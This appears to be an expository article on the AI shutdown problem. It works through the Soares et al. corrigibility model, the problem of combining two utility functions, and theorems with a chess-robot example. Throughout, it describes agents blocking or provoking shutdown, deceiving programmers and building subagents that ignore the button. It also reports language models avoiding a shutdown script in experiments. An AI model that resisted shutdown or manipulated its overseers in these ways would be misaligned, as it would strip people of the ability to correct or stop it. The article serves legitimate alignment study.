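# Combining a Normal Utility Function with a Shutdown Utility Function

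## The shutdown problem and why an agent would resist

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators press a shutdown button, doesn't try to block or provoke the press, and otherwise does its work well. In this literature, an agent is a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one whose results score best against some goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem the form that later writers start from. Three of its four authors, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The fourth, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a first proposal for a shutdown switch in a 2010 technical report. The paper came out in October 2014 with a short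 MIRI announcement, *New paper*, and the four presented it in January 2015 at a workshop at AAAI, a large annual AI conference, in Austin, Texas.

Most machines don't raise the shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no information that people could turn it off and no means of stopping them, so its goal makes no difference to whether it stops. The problem arises with an agent that can model its own off-switch and do something about it. Soares and colleagues suggest that such an agent might consider disabling the shutdown code, physically guarding the button, manipulating the programmers into not pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

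### Utility functions and expected utility

The argument that an agent would use those options rests on a piece of standard decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The number need not measure pleasure or self-interest; most decision theorists today read it simply as a measure of preference. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

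EU(a) = Σ P(o; a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An expected utility maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. Words such as "wants" and "prefers" are shorthand when applied to a machine. Thornley uses them to mean that the agent acts as if it wanted something, just as MuZero acts as if it wanted checkmate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility formula with a walk on a day with a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella means a dry but encumbered walk, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does. The expected utility of taking it is 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the umbrella.

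If we multiply all of those utilities by 3 and add 7, taking the umbrella is worth 22 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 37 = 19. The gap has tripled, but the choice is the same. This holds for any utility function. If U′ = s·U + c with s > 0, every action's expected utility under U′ is s times its old value plus c, because probabilities add up to one, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The unit and zero point of a utility function are therefore arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

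Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, however, can change the agent's choice. Suppose the wet walk scores 2, the walk with the umbrella 4 and the dry walk without it 8. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the maximizer leaves it at home. Rescaling is also guaranteed to preserve the agent's choices only if it applies to the whole function. If a designer adds a constant to the utilities of some outcomes but not others, the agent may behave quite differently, which becomes important when one agent has to work with two functions.

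### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The best-known early version of the argument is by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes tendencies, including self-protection, that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the same paper, he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it assigns very low utility to any action that lets people turn it off.

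Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It expects to win 100 if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that the operators will switch it off before it plays any. It could disable the switch, but the time this takes would mean winning 2 fewer games. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 = 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 98 if it disables it. Disabling the switch would be better as long as it lost the robot fewer than 10 games, which is the probability of shutdown multiplied by the number of games shutdown would lose. The robot would therefore have reason to block even a very unlikely shutdown if doing so lost it few enough games.

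This utility function has no term for survival. The same reasoning would apply if the agent's goal were making paperclips or fetching coffee instead of playing chess, which is why Soares and colleagues say that an agent has incentives to prevent its own shutdown for almost any utility function. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

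The same reasoning applies to attempts to change the goal while leaving the machine on. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers as well. The robot would resist because time spent on checkers is time lost to chess. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes a function U and then learns that its programmers had meant to give it a different function, U*. The discovery changes the agent's predictions about what the programmers will do next, but it does not change how the agent scores outcomes, and a switch to U* is a loss according to U. The agent therefore has a reason to hide the discrepancy. However, Omohundro notes that a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is worse by its current one, as when the only other prospect is shutdown.

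The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned how much the phrase "almost any" can support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent that also gives weight to human preferences may likewise lose more by resisting shutdown than it gains. He is right that the argument for resistance needs an assumption about everything the agent values, and the chess robot makes that argument look easy because it values only one thing. But his objection is less reassuring for whoever has to write the utility function. Soares and colleagues assume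 that programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly at the first attempt, and the weight on human preferences is one thing programmers could get wrong.

Evidence from existing systems is mixed. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. Unclear instructions account for much of this. A prompt telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though only to 72% for Grok 4, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by spelling out how to comply. The experiment bears only loosely on Omohundro's argument, because nobody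 wrote a utility function for these models to maximize, but it shows that a system instructed to finish a task can treat shutdown as an obstacle to the task.

### Why a shutdown routine in the code is not enough

A few lines of code that halt the program after someone presses the shutdown button can stop a simple program without changing its goal. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this fails for an agent that can read and edit its own code.

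An agent's code searches for plans that produce many paperclips, and a programmer adds a function that suspends the agent to disk when someone presses a button. The search still scores plans by paperclips alone. Once the agent can predict what the new function does, it can consider deleting that function, which would lead to more paperclips than leaving it in. The agent might also conceal the deletion. Arbital calls such code reflectively inconsistent because part of the program works against the program's goal, which gives the program a reason to rewrite itself.

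Restricting the agent does not remove that reason. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro considered operating-system barriers that keep a system away from its own machine code, and a built-in revulsion to self-modification. He thought a capable system would treat each as a problem to solve. It could build a second agent to run the forbidden computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and change that instead.

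Soares and colleagues make a similar case against penalties. A designer could subtract utility when the agent deceives the programmers, blocks the shutdown button, or builds agents without buttons. But an agent that benefits from the programmers' false beliefs would still benefit from them after the penalty is added. The penalty covers only what the designer defines as deception, so the agent has a reason to search for ways of influencing the programmers that fall outside the definition. Soares and colleagues object to the search even if it finds nothing, because "any code that runs the search seems dangerous". They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They also doubt that making an agent unsure of its goal is enough. They want an agent that never has an incentive to resist.

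The remaining option is to include shutdown in the utility function, so that the agent gets more utility from shutting down than from continuing once the button is pressed. Deleting its shutdown routine would then lower its expected utility, and if it had no such routine, it would have a reason to write one.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, divides the problem into two parts. The first is to write a utility function whose best attainable outcome is a safe suspension, with no hidden copy left running to pursue the old goal. The second is to make the agent switch to that function when the shutdown button is pressed, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and colleagues take on the second part.

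### The five requirements

Their setting has two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is the score for ordinary work. The programmers wrote it as a first attempt at their own goals, and it may be mistaken. The shutdown utility function, U_S, is a score that rewards shutting down safely. The task is to build from these a single combined utility function, U, such that an agent maximizing U behaves as follows:

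1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in any other way.
4. It has reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it maximizes U_N.

The fourth requirement rules out a strategy that Omohundro describes, in which a system guards against its own destruction by making copies of itself or proxies that serve the same goal. The fifth keeps the other four from being satisfied trivially, since a machine that does nothing would never interfere with its button. Thornley points out that if researchers can offer only agents that shut down reliably and do little else, developers may choose useful agents that do not shut down.

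The third requirement is open to dispute. Thorstad drops it from his version of the problem because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues are instead concerned with an agent that finds shutdown rewarding and tries to bring it about. They offer the five requirements only as a minimum and say they are unsure what corrigible behaviour entails. In 2015 they knew of no function that met all five.

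*Corrigibility* calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself. Shutdown is a crude form of correction, which makes it convenient to model formally. The paper says, when introducing the problem and again in its conclusion, that these methods are not expected to be used to install literal buttons in real agents. The button is a toy model for studying corrigibility in general. The paper considers it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning "will look nothing like" a combination of two utility functions.

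In the toy model, though, the question is precise enough to have a mathematical answer: given U_N and U_S, what single function U meets all five requirements?

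## Setting up the model and writing the two utility functions

Soares and colleagues pose that question in a three-step model. The agent acts, learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The model leaves out almost everything about a real machine, but the agent can still interfere with the button before the press and obey or carry on after it.

### The three steps

The agent first picks an action, a1, from a finite set A1. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o, from a finite set O. (In the earlier formula for expected utility, o stood for an outcome, but from here on it stands for an observation.) The subset Press of O contains the observations showing that the programmers have pressed the button. Finally, the agent picks a second action, a2, from a finite set A2.

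An outcome is now the whole triple (a1, o, a2), and the utility function U(a1, o, a2) gives it one number. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, contrasts this with the more common practice, in which a reward function scores the immediate effect of each action and the agent adds up the scores, counting later ones for less. Scoring the whole history lets the designer value the second action in light of what came before it. For example, shutting down can be worth a lot after a press and little without one, and it can be worth less if the agent started something at the first step that it can no longer stop.

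The last part of the model is p(o; a1), the probability that the agent will observe o after taking a1. The semicolon marks a1 as an action the agent takes, while a vertical bar precedes events it only learns about. In his own version of the problem, Thornley stresses that such probabilities are the agent's beliefs and need not match any objective chance. If the agent wrongly believes that flattery makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, the calculation uses that belief, because the agent acts on it.

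An action in this model can be very large, so a1 may stand for ten minutes of work or several years of it. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, an online post that reuses the set-up, one action can include many smaller ones, including the creation of other agents. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a closely related model in which a human sends one shutdown request between two decisions by an AI system. They model only one request because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, and because any decision in a longer interaction can be treated as the second, with everything before it grouped into the first.

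### Reasoning backwards from the second action

The agent plans from the end. Once it has taken a1 and observed o, the model contains nothing else to be uncertain about, so the agent picks whichever second action has the highest utility. Soares and colleagues write this choice as A2(a1, o):

A2(a1, o) = argmax over a2 of U(a1, o, a2)

where "argmax" means the option that makes the quantity largest. The agent can work this out in advance for every first action and every observation, so it knows how well it would do in each case. It then averages over the observations and picks the first action with the best average:

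chosen first action = argmax over a1 of Σ p(o; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)), summed over all observations o.

Thornley states this way of planning as a separate condition, Backward Induction, under which the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses that prediction to evaluate its current options. He points out that the agent only has to think one step ahead, not see the future, and he finds it hard to imagine how an agent that couldn't do this would be useful. Thorstad notes that some authors reject backward induction as a principle for choices over time, though he does not object to it himself. The assumption is mild in the three-step model because one fixed U governs both choices, so the agent's later choice never conflicts with its earlier plan.

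Consider the chess robot again, with invented numbers. Its U_N counts the games it wins in a day. Its first action takes up the morning, the operators may press the button at noon, and its second action takes up the afternoon. The robot has three possible first actions:

| First action | What the robot does in the morning | Work value: games won by evening if nobody presses | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
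| WORK | Plays chess | 100 | 0.2 |
| BLOCK | Plays chess, but takes time off to jam the button | 98 | 0.05 |
| PRESS | Plays chess, but takes time off to provoke the operators into pressing | 98 | 0.8 |

PRESS, in capitals, is something the robot does, while Press is the set of observations that show the button has been pressed. In the simplest version of the model, the agent can observe only Pr (the programmers have pressed the button) or ¬Pr ("not Pr", they haven't), so Press has one member, Pr.

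Soares and colleagues write the work value as v_N and define it as

v_N(a1) = U_N(a1, ¬Pr, A2(a1, ¬Pr)).

The work value v_N(a1) is the U_N score that the agent reaches if it takes a1, nobody presses the button, and it then does the best it can. Suppose the robot chose WORK and has won 40 games by noon. If nobody has pressed, it can shut down and finish the day on 40, or play on and finish on 100. It plays on, so v_N(WORK) is 100. The work value depends on the first action even though the agent always does its best afterwards, because a wasted morning lowers the score it can reach by the end of the day. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal online companion to the 2015 paper, emphasises that the first action affects both the work value and the chance of a press. An agent may therefore accept a loss in one to change the other.

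BLOCK and PRESS are trades of this kind. BLOCK gives up some work value to make a press less likely, and PRESS gives up some to make a press more likely. Soares and colleagues warn that this pattern does not define manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press. The numbers would look like those for BLOCK, but the behaviour would be harmless. Some manipulation also gives up no work value and so doesn't fit the pattern. The pattern is still useful because the agent gives up work value to change the chance of a press. If the robot picks BLOCK over WORK, it gives up two games and gains only a lower chance of a press.

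A robot that maximized U_N alone would pick WORK. In this model a press affects the robot only by changing what it observes, so after a press it would keep playing and win its 100 games. WORK is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100, and the other two actions are worth 98. This robot has no reason to block the button or to get it pressed, so it meets the second and third requirements. But it meets them only because it ignores the button, so it fails the first. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, had a reason to disable its switch because the switch cut the power.

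Nalisnick's *The Off-Switch Problem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, shows the difference as a diagram. With traditional technology, the sequence ends with the human's decision. With an agent, there is an extra step in which it must agree to shut down. Carey and Everitt's model covers both cases, since a request may also stop the system at once and override its second decision, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. Soares and colleagues leave out forced shutdown, so whether the agent stops after a press depends entirely on the value that U gives to stopping. This is why the programmers need a second utility function.

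### What each assumption does

Soares and colleagues treat U_N as untrusted. If it could be trusted, there would be little need for a shutdown button. Nalisnick explains why using a utility function that assigns 0 to shutting down, positive utility to anything good for everyone, and negative utility to anything bad. An agent with that function would shut itself down whenever it expected to do harm, without waiting for a request, and would ignore a request only if continuing was better. The argument fails when the function is only an approximation, because the agent may then expect positive utility from doing damage.

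Only the programmers distrust U_N. The agent has no information in the model that U_N might be wrong, and the programmers' real goals don't appear in the formulas. We can therefore use the 2015 model to work out whether an agent obeys the button and whether it interferes with it, but not whether the shutdown benefited anyone. Carey and Everitt do include the human's utility as a variable, and they call an AI system's policy beneficial if the expected human utility is at least zero.

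U_S is also an input to the model. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a specification of it, and note in a footnote that this is unrealistic. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* makes the same assumption about both functions, while admitting that nobody knows how to construct either, because it greatly simplifies the problem and still leaves enough structure to show where the obstacles are. This seems right for negative results. If an agent misbehaves even with a perfect U_S, the fault must be in how the designer combined the two functions. But if a combination worked in the model, the programmers would still not have a U_S to put into it.

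The model also assumes that the observation is reliable, so an agent that observes Pr never has to consider whether the button malfunctioned or a stranger pressed it. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* lists this among the difficulties it sets aside, because the agent's notion of "pressed" has to match the operators' and keep matching as the agent learns more and its concepts change. The assumption also makes quite different kinds of interference look alike in the model, since talking the programmers out of pressing the button and cutting the wire behind it both lower the probability of observing Pr.

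Manipulation is possible because the model assumes that the agent knows how its first action changes the chance of a press. If the chance were 0.2 whatever the robot did in the morning, BLOCK and PRESS would each just lose two games. The programmers appear in the model only as a chance of pressing after each first action, with no goals or strategies of their own. Holtman explicitly makes the same choice, using one probability function for people, their emotions and their institutions along with the weather and falling apples. Carey and Everitt also treat the human's request as part of the environment, so their model can describe people who ask for shutdown at the wrong moments. An earlier model of the problem, the off-switch game, covers only more or less rational people.

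In the simplest version, finally, the button is the only thing the agent is uncertain about. The robot knows exactly how many games it will win after each first action if nobody presses. That is what allows v_N to be a single known score. Soares and colleagues later drop this restriction and let O be any finite set. The robot might also find out at noon whether its afternoon opponent is weak or strong, which makes four possible observations, two of them in Press. The work value then becomes an average:

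v_N(a1) = E[U_N | O ∉ Press; a1]

Here E is the expected value, the vertical bar means "given that", and O ∉ Press means that the observation does not show a press. Suppose the robot gets 100 wins against a weak opponent and 60 against a strong one, the two opponents are equally likely, and the operators' decision doesn't depend on the opponent. The work value is then 80. The average covers only the cases without a press, so an action that changes which cases those are can change v_N, even if it doesn't make the robot better at chess.

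### A simple shutdown utility function

Arbital gives an informal account of what the shutdown function should reward. The agent should halt its current tasks in a way that minimizes their further impact, and then settle into a quiet state in which it no longer optimizes anything. Soares and colleagues begin with something much simpler. They assume that the programmers have a yes-or-no test, Sh, which picks out the second actions that count as a shutdown, and that at least one available action passes it. For every first action a1,

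U_S(a1, Pr, a2) = c_high if a2 passes the test Sh, and c_low otherwise,

where c_high and c_low are constants and c_high is the larger. In the chess example, shutting down for the afternoon passes the test and playing on fails it.

Taken alone, U_S leads to the same choices whether the constants are 1 and 0 or 500 and −500, since that only rescales it. But c_high must be strictly larger. If the two constants were equal, every second action would be as good as every other. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* explains that this would leave the agent's behaviour undefined rather than make it do nothing. Its internal systems might carry on under their own inertia and produce something coherent and harmful. A shutdown function therefore has to single out harmless behaviour.

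Because some second action always passes the test, an agent that maximizes U_S after a press always gets c_high. It has no reason to disobey and get c_low, so c_low does not affect its choice of first action. The running example therefore needs only one more number, the shutdown payoff c, which the robot gets if the operators press the button, whether it chose WORK, BLOCK or PRESS in the morning. The value of c, which is not yet set, makes no difference to an agent with U_S alone, but it will matter a great deal when c appears in the same function as a work value of 100.

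### When the agent has built machines that ignore the button

The simple U_S takes a1 as an input but does not depend on it. That is good enough for a robot that only plays chess. Soares and colleagues abandon this version once the agent can create other agents, because the original hardware may then shut down while a successor it built earlier keeps working.

They describe an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machinery comes to a safe halt when someone presses the shutdown button, or it can leave that feature out. After a press, the agent's best second action may be the same in both cases: it switches off its own computer. The simple function then gives the same score to a quiet building site and to one where the cranes are still moving. A better function would have to tell them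 apart, as in this illustration with invented scores:

| First action | After the press | Simple U_S | U_S that takes account of a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that obeys the button | Agent off, machinery halted | 10 | 10 |
| Write software that ignores the button | Agent off, machinery running | 10 | 2 |

By the second action, it may be too late to do anything about the cranes. The agent's first action determines whether a complete shutdown is possible, so U_S must depend on that action to reward complete shutdowns.

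Carey and Everitt build the distinction into their model. One variable records whether the AI system decides to obey the request, and another records whether the system and all its subagents have shut down. A system that has created subagents it cannot control may decide to obey and still not shut down. Carey and Everitt count a system as obedient only if it and all its subagents shut down.

They also add a condition on the system's earlier behavior. A system is "cautious" if people can always shut it down without harm, meaning that the expected human utility after a shutdown is at least zero. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by taking over control of a hospital's ventilators. Even people who fully understood the situation would then have good reason not to shut it down.

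Some successful shutdowns are also better than others. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI system that coordinates drones around the world. Its operators would want it to land the drones before switching itself off, rather than let them drop out of the sky. A natural way to express this is to give the careful shutdown more utility than the reckless one, and both more than carrying on. This requires at least three utility levels, while the simple function has two. The careful shutdown may also depend on preparation, since the drones can only land safely if the system has kept them within reach of a landing site.

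It is less clear how much preparation U_S should reward. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should be willing to spend on keeping its ability to shut down. They rule out "whatever it takes", since an agent with that instruction could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it would be able to stop. They don't propose a figure, and it is hard to see how they could without knowing the agent's purpose.

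### Why "shut down safely" is hard to define

All of this still requires somebody to write the test Sh. For an agent that runs on one computer and has had little contact with the outside world, Soares and colleagues think it is easy to imagine that shutting down means suspending itself to disk and turning off the power. The harder case they give is an agent that has started constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it dismantles everything it has started to build, parts of it must stay active for hours or days after the signal. During that time the agent is pursuing U_S with all its abilities, so U_S has to correctly specify how to demolish a building as well as how to turn off a computer.

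The same problem is worse if the site contains something dangerous. Soares and colleagues suspect that any shutdown policy that requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials is open to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an agent satisfies the letter of its goal but violates the intention behind it. They don't give an example, but suppose the rule is that no dangerous material may remain on the site. The agent could then tip it into a nearby river. If the rule is instead that the material must be as safe as possible, the agent has a reason to keep taking over land, equipment and people to make it slightly safer.

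An agent can also be too thorough about shutting itself down. Arbital considers an agent whose goal is to be off and stay off. Because there is always a remote chance that an accident will switch it back on, it might first create a subagent that takes over all the matter in the universe to guard against this. A reader's comment below the article suggests changing the goal to running a particular power-off routine with a probability above 99.999%, so that the agent would gain nothing from further certainty. The commenter then notes that an AI system might get around this by copying itself, since the goal covers only the routine and a copy elsewhere could keep working after the routine had run.

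A definition can also look successful because the agent it applies to can't do very much. Arbital points out that a rock satisfies any demand for harmless inactivity. It therefore asks for a function that makes a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else, when the same agent would make paperclips if given a paperclip function. The function should be safe even if the agent could bring about any outcome directly. The chess robot is a poor test of U_S by that standard because its only alternative to shutting down is playing more chess, so almost any sensible U_S would work for it.

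Another question is how far the shutdown should extend. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines an AI system that paints a car pink by building nanomachines that replicate themselves. Pressing a shutdown button could stop the system from taking any further action without affecting the nanomachines already at work. An abort button would require the system to have built the nanomachines so that it could call them all off at any time with very little further action. Arbital considers a function for safe aborting better to have but harder to write, and suggests working on shutdown first.

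Shutdown and abort functions are probably not so separate. The fourth requirement already covers subagents, which must obey shutdown commands, and self-replicating machines that carry out the agent's plan look much like subagents. If they count as subagents, U_S has to cover most of what an abort function would. If they don't, the agent can pass its shutdown test while the machines keep painting.

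*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, counts it as an advantage that shutdown is easier to define than plausible alternatives. Shutdown can still be hard to specify, since the alternatives include everything people value. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* expects simpler goals than everything people value to be enough, because a shutdown button is meant to let people experiment with goals they aren't sure of. But it adds that the shutdown function itself definitely has to work. Programmers who discover a mistake in U_N can press the button, but they may discover a mistake in U_S only after pressing it.

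## Joining the two functions at the button

The simplest way to combine U_N and U_S is to let the button decide which of them applies. Soares and colleagues write this rule, the plain switch, as

U(a1, ¬Pr, a2) = U_N(a1, ¬Pr, a2)

U(a1, Pr, a2) = U_S(a1, Pr, a2).

The agent scores everything it has done by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Since c_high is larger than c_low, the agent shuts down after a press, so the plain switch meets the first of the five requirements.

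The agent has to pick its first action before it knows which function will apply, so it averages over the two cases:

EU(a1) = p(¬Pr; a1) · v_N(a1) + p(Pr; a1) · c_high.

The chance of no press multiplies the work value, and the chance of a press multiplies the shutdown payoff. With c standing for c_high, the chess robot's three actions score as follows:

| First action | Score | c = 0 | c = 150 |
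|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × c | 80 | 110 |
| BLOCK | 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × c | 93.1 | 100.6 |
| PRESS | 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × c | 19.6 | 139.6 |

WORK wins the most games, but the robot doesn't choose it at either shutdown payoff. It takes time off to jam the button if shutdown is worth nothing, and to provoke the operators if shutdown is worth 150.

A robot with U_N alone would have chosen WORK, because a press would have taken nothing away from it. Under the plain switch, a press replaces the whole day's score with c, including the games the robot won before noon. At c = 0, WORK carries a 20% risk of ending the day with nothing, so the robot does better by giving up two games to cut that risk to 5%. Its dislike of the button comes from joining the two functions at that payoff, not from either function alone.

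### The payoff as a rate of exchange

The constants 1 and 0 lead to the same choices as 500 and −500 when U_S is used alone, but not in the plain switch. With c = 1, WORK scores 80.2, BLOCK 93.15 and PRESS 20.4, so the robot jams the button. With c = 500, WORK scores 180, BLOCK 118.1 and PRESS 419.6, so the robot provokes a press.

Both versions of U_S still lead to the same choices once somebody has pressed the button. The difference arises because the rescaling applies to only some of the outcomes that the combined function covers.

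In the plain switch, c sets the exchange rate between work and shutdown. A payoff of 50 makes a shutdown after a press worth as much to the robot as winning 50 games. Neither U_N nor U_S contains that rate, so their numbers can't be compared directly, just as a higher number in Fahrenheit than in Celsius doesn't show that a day was warmer. Temperatures have a correct conversion, but work and shutdown have none until the programmers choose one.

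The unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so preferences about chess don't determine them for U_N, and preferences about ways of stopping don't determine them for U_S. To set c, the programmers also need a comparison between a day with a press and a day without one, which neither list of preferences includes. But a robot that prefers one of those days to the other has a reason to influence the button. The plain switch therefore depends on the kind of preference that the second and third requirements were meant to keep from affecting the robot's choices.

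A change to U_N can also cause trouble. Suppose c is 150 and the programmers, for unrelated reasons, start counting ten points for each win. The robot's preferences about chess stay the same, but WORK now scores 830, BLOCK 938.5 and PRESS 316. The robot provoked a press before the change, but with the same c it now jams the button.

Giving both functions the same range doesn't fix the rate. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016, describes a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron. While the button is off, the robot gets 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Once the button is on, it gets 1 if it has safely suspended itself and 0 otherwise. Suspending itself is easy, but it can never be sure that the cauldron will stay full. If it is 95% confident about the cauldron and almost certain that it can suspend itself, it expects about 0.95 from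 work and nearly 1 from shutdown, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. Yudkowsky adds that if suspension looked riskier than filling the cauldron, the robot would try to stop people from pressing the button.

A similar problem arises when researchers train agents with rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If every step reduces the agent's reward, its best policy is to get to the goal. If a constant is added that makes the reward for each step positive, its best policy is to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. The constant would make no difference if every run lasted equally long, but here it changes the value of ending relative to continuing. It is also hard to learn from data, because under a common model of how people compare two stretches of an agent's behaviour, adding it doesn't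 change the predicted comparisons. The paper reports that this problem arose dramatically in its experiments.

A fixed rate can also go wrong because the amount of work grows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot whose utility is the sum of a score for its task and a constant, γ, which it receives if it is on or off as the human wants. This constant rewards obedience, whereas c rewards shutdown after a press, but both have to compete with the value of work. For a single task, γ is large enough if it exceeds the biggest difference the task could make. If the robot has several tasks, it weighs γ against all of them together, so γ has to grow with their number, which has no upper limit. Likewise, a payoff of 150 would be large compared with one day of the chess robot's games but small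 compared with ten days of them.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a robot that learns its shutdown preference from examples instead of getting it from a programmer. If the examples don't record whether the human wanted a shutdown at the time, the robot learns one preference for all occasions. It then tries to cause shutdown if people preferred shutdown in most of the examples, and tries to prevent it if they mostly preferred that the robot keep running. So the mix of examples may determine which failure occurs, without anyone having picked a number.

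### Theorem 1: a low payoff makes blocking worthwhile

Soares and colleagues express the exchange-rate problem as two theorems. Each compares a default action, such as WORK, with an action that gives up some work value to change the chance of a press. Under Theorem 1, for any default and any blocking action, there is a number ζ (zeta) such that the blocking action has the higher expected utility if c_high is below ζ.

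The proof uses three quantities. Let q be the chance of no press under WORK, which is 0.8 in the example. Let χ be the work value lost by choosing BLOCK over WORK, here 100 − 98 = 2. Let δ be the amount by which BLOCK reduces the chance of a press, here 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. By the definition of a blocking action, χ and δ are both positive.

Since v_N(WORK) equals v_N(BLOCK) + χ, the two scores are

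EU(WORK) = q · (v_N(BLOCK) + χ) + (1 − q) · c

EU(BLOCK) = (q + δ) · v_N(BLOCK) + (1 − q − δ) · c.

Subtract the top line from the bottom one. The terms that both contain cancel, which leaves

EU(BLOCK) − EU(WORK) = δ · (v_N(BLOCK) − c) − q · χ.

The positive part is the robot's gain from blocking, since with probability δ it ends the day with BLOCK's work value instead of c. The negative part is its loss from blocking, since with probability q nobody would have pressed the button anyway and the robot has given up χ for nothing.

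Blocking wins when the difference is greater than zero. Dividing by δ and rearranging gives the condition

c < v_N(BLOCK) − q · χ / δ.

The right-hand side is ζ, which proves the theorem. For the robot, ζ is 98 − 0.8 × 2 / 0.15 = 87.33. BLOCK scores higher than WORK at any payoff below that.

Because the robot always collects c after a press, c_low doesn't appear in the threshold. Lowering c_low from 0 to −1,000 to make the robot more obedient would therefore not change its incentive to block.

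The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists, but the threshold may be very low. If the only way to jam the button loses the robot 50 games, the threshold is 50 − 0.8 × 50 / 0.15, or about −217, and a robot with c = 0 would leave the button alone. The robot's incentive to block the button depends on how many games it would lose by doing so and how much that would reduce the chance of a press. The chess robot would give up as many as 15.8 games at c = 0, or 7.9 at c = 50, to cut that chance from 20% to 5%.

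### Theorem 2: a high payoff makes pressing worthwhile

Theorem 2 is the counterpart of Theorem 1 for an action that gives up work value to make a press more likely. For any default and any pressing action, the pressing action has the higher expected utility if c_high is large enough. Soares and colleagues omit the proof, noting that it is symmetric to the first. It goes as follows.

Let q be the chance of no press under WORK, as before. Let χ now be the work value that PRESS gives up, which is again 2. Let η (eta) be the amount by which PRESS raises the chance of a press, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The scores are

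EU(WORK) = q · (v_N(PRESS) + χ) + (1 − q) · c

EU(PRESS) = (q − η) · v_N(PRESS) + (1 − q + η) · c.

Subtracting gives

EU(PRESS) − EU(WORK) = η · (c − v_N(PRESS)) − q · χ,

which is greater than zero when

c > v_N(PRESS) + q · χ / η.

The threshold for the robot is 98 + 0.8 × 2 / 0.6 = 100.67. Above it, PRESS scores higher than WORK. Holtman found both failures in a simulated car factory, where the agent lobbied for a later press when the reward after a press was low and for an earlier press when that reward was high.

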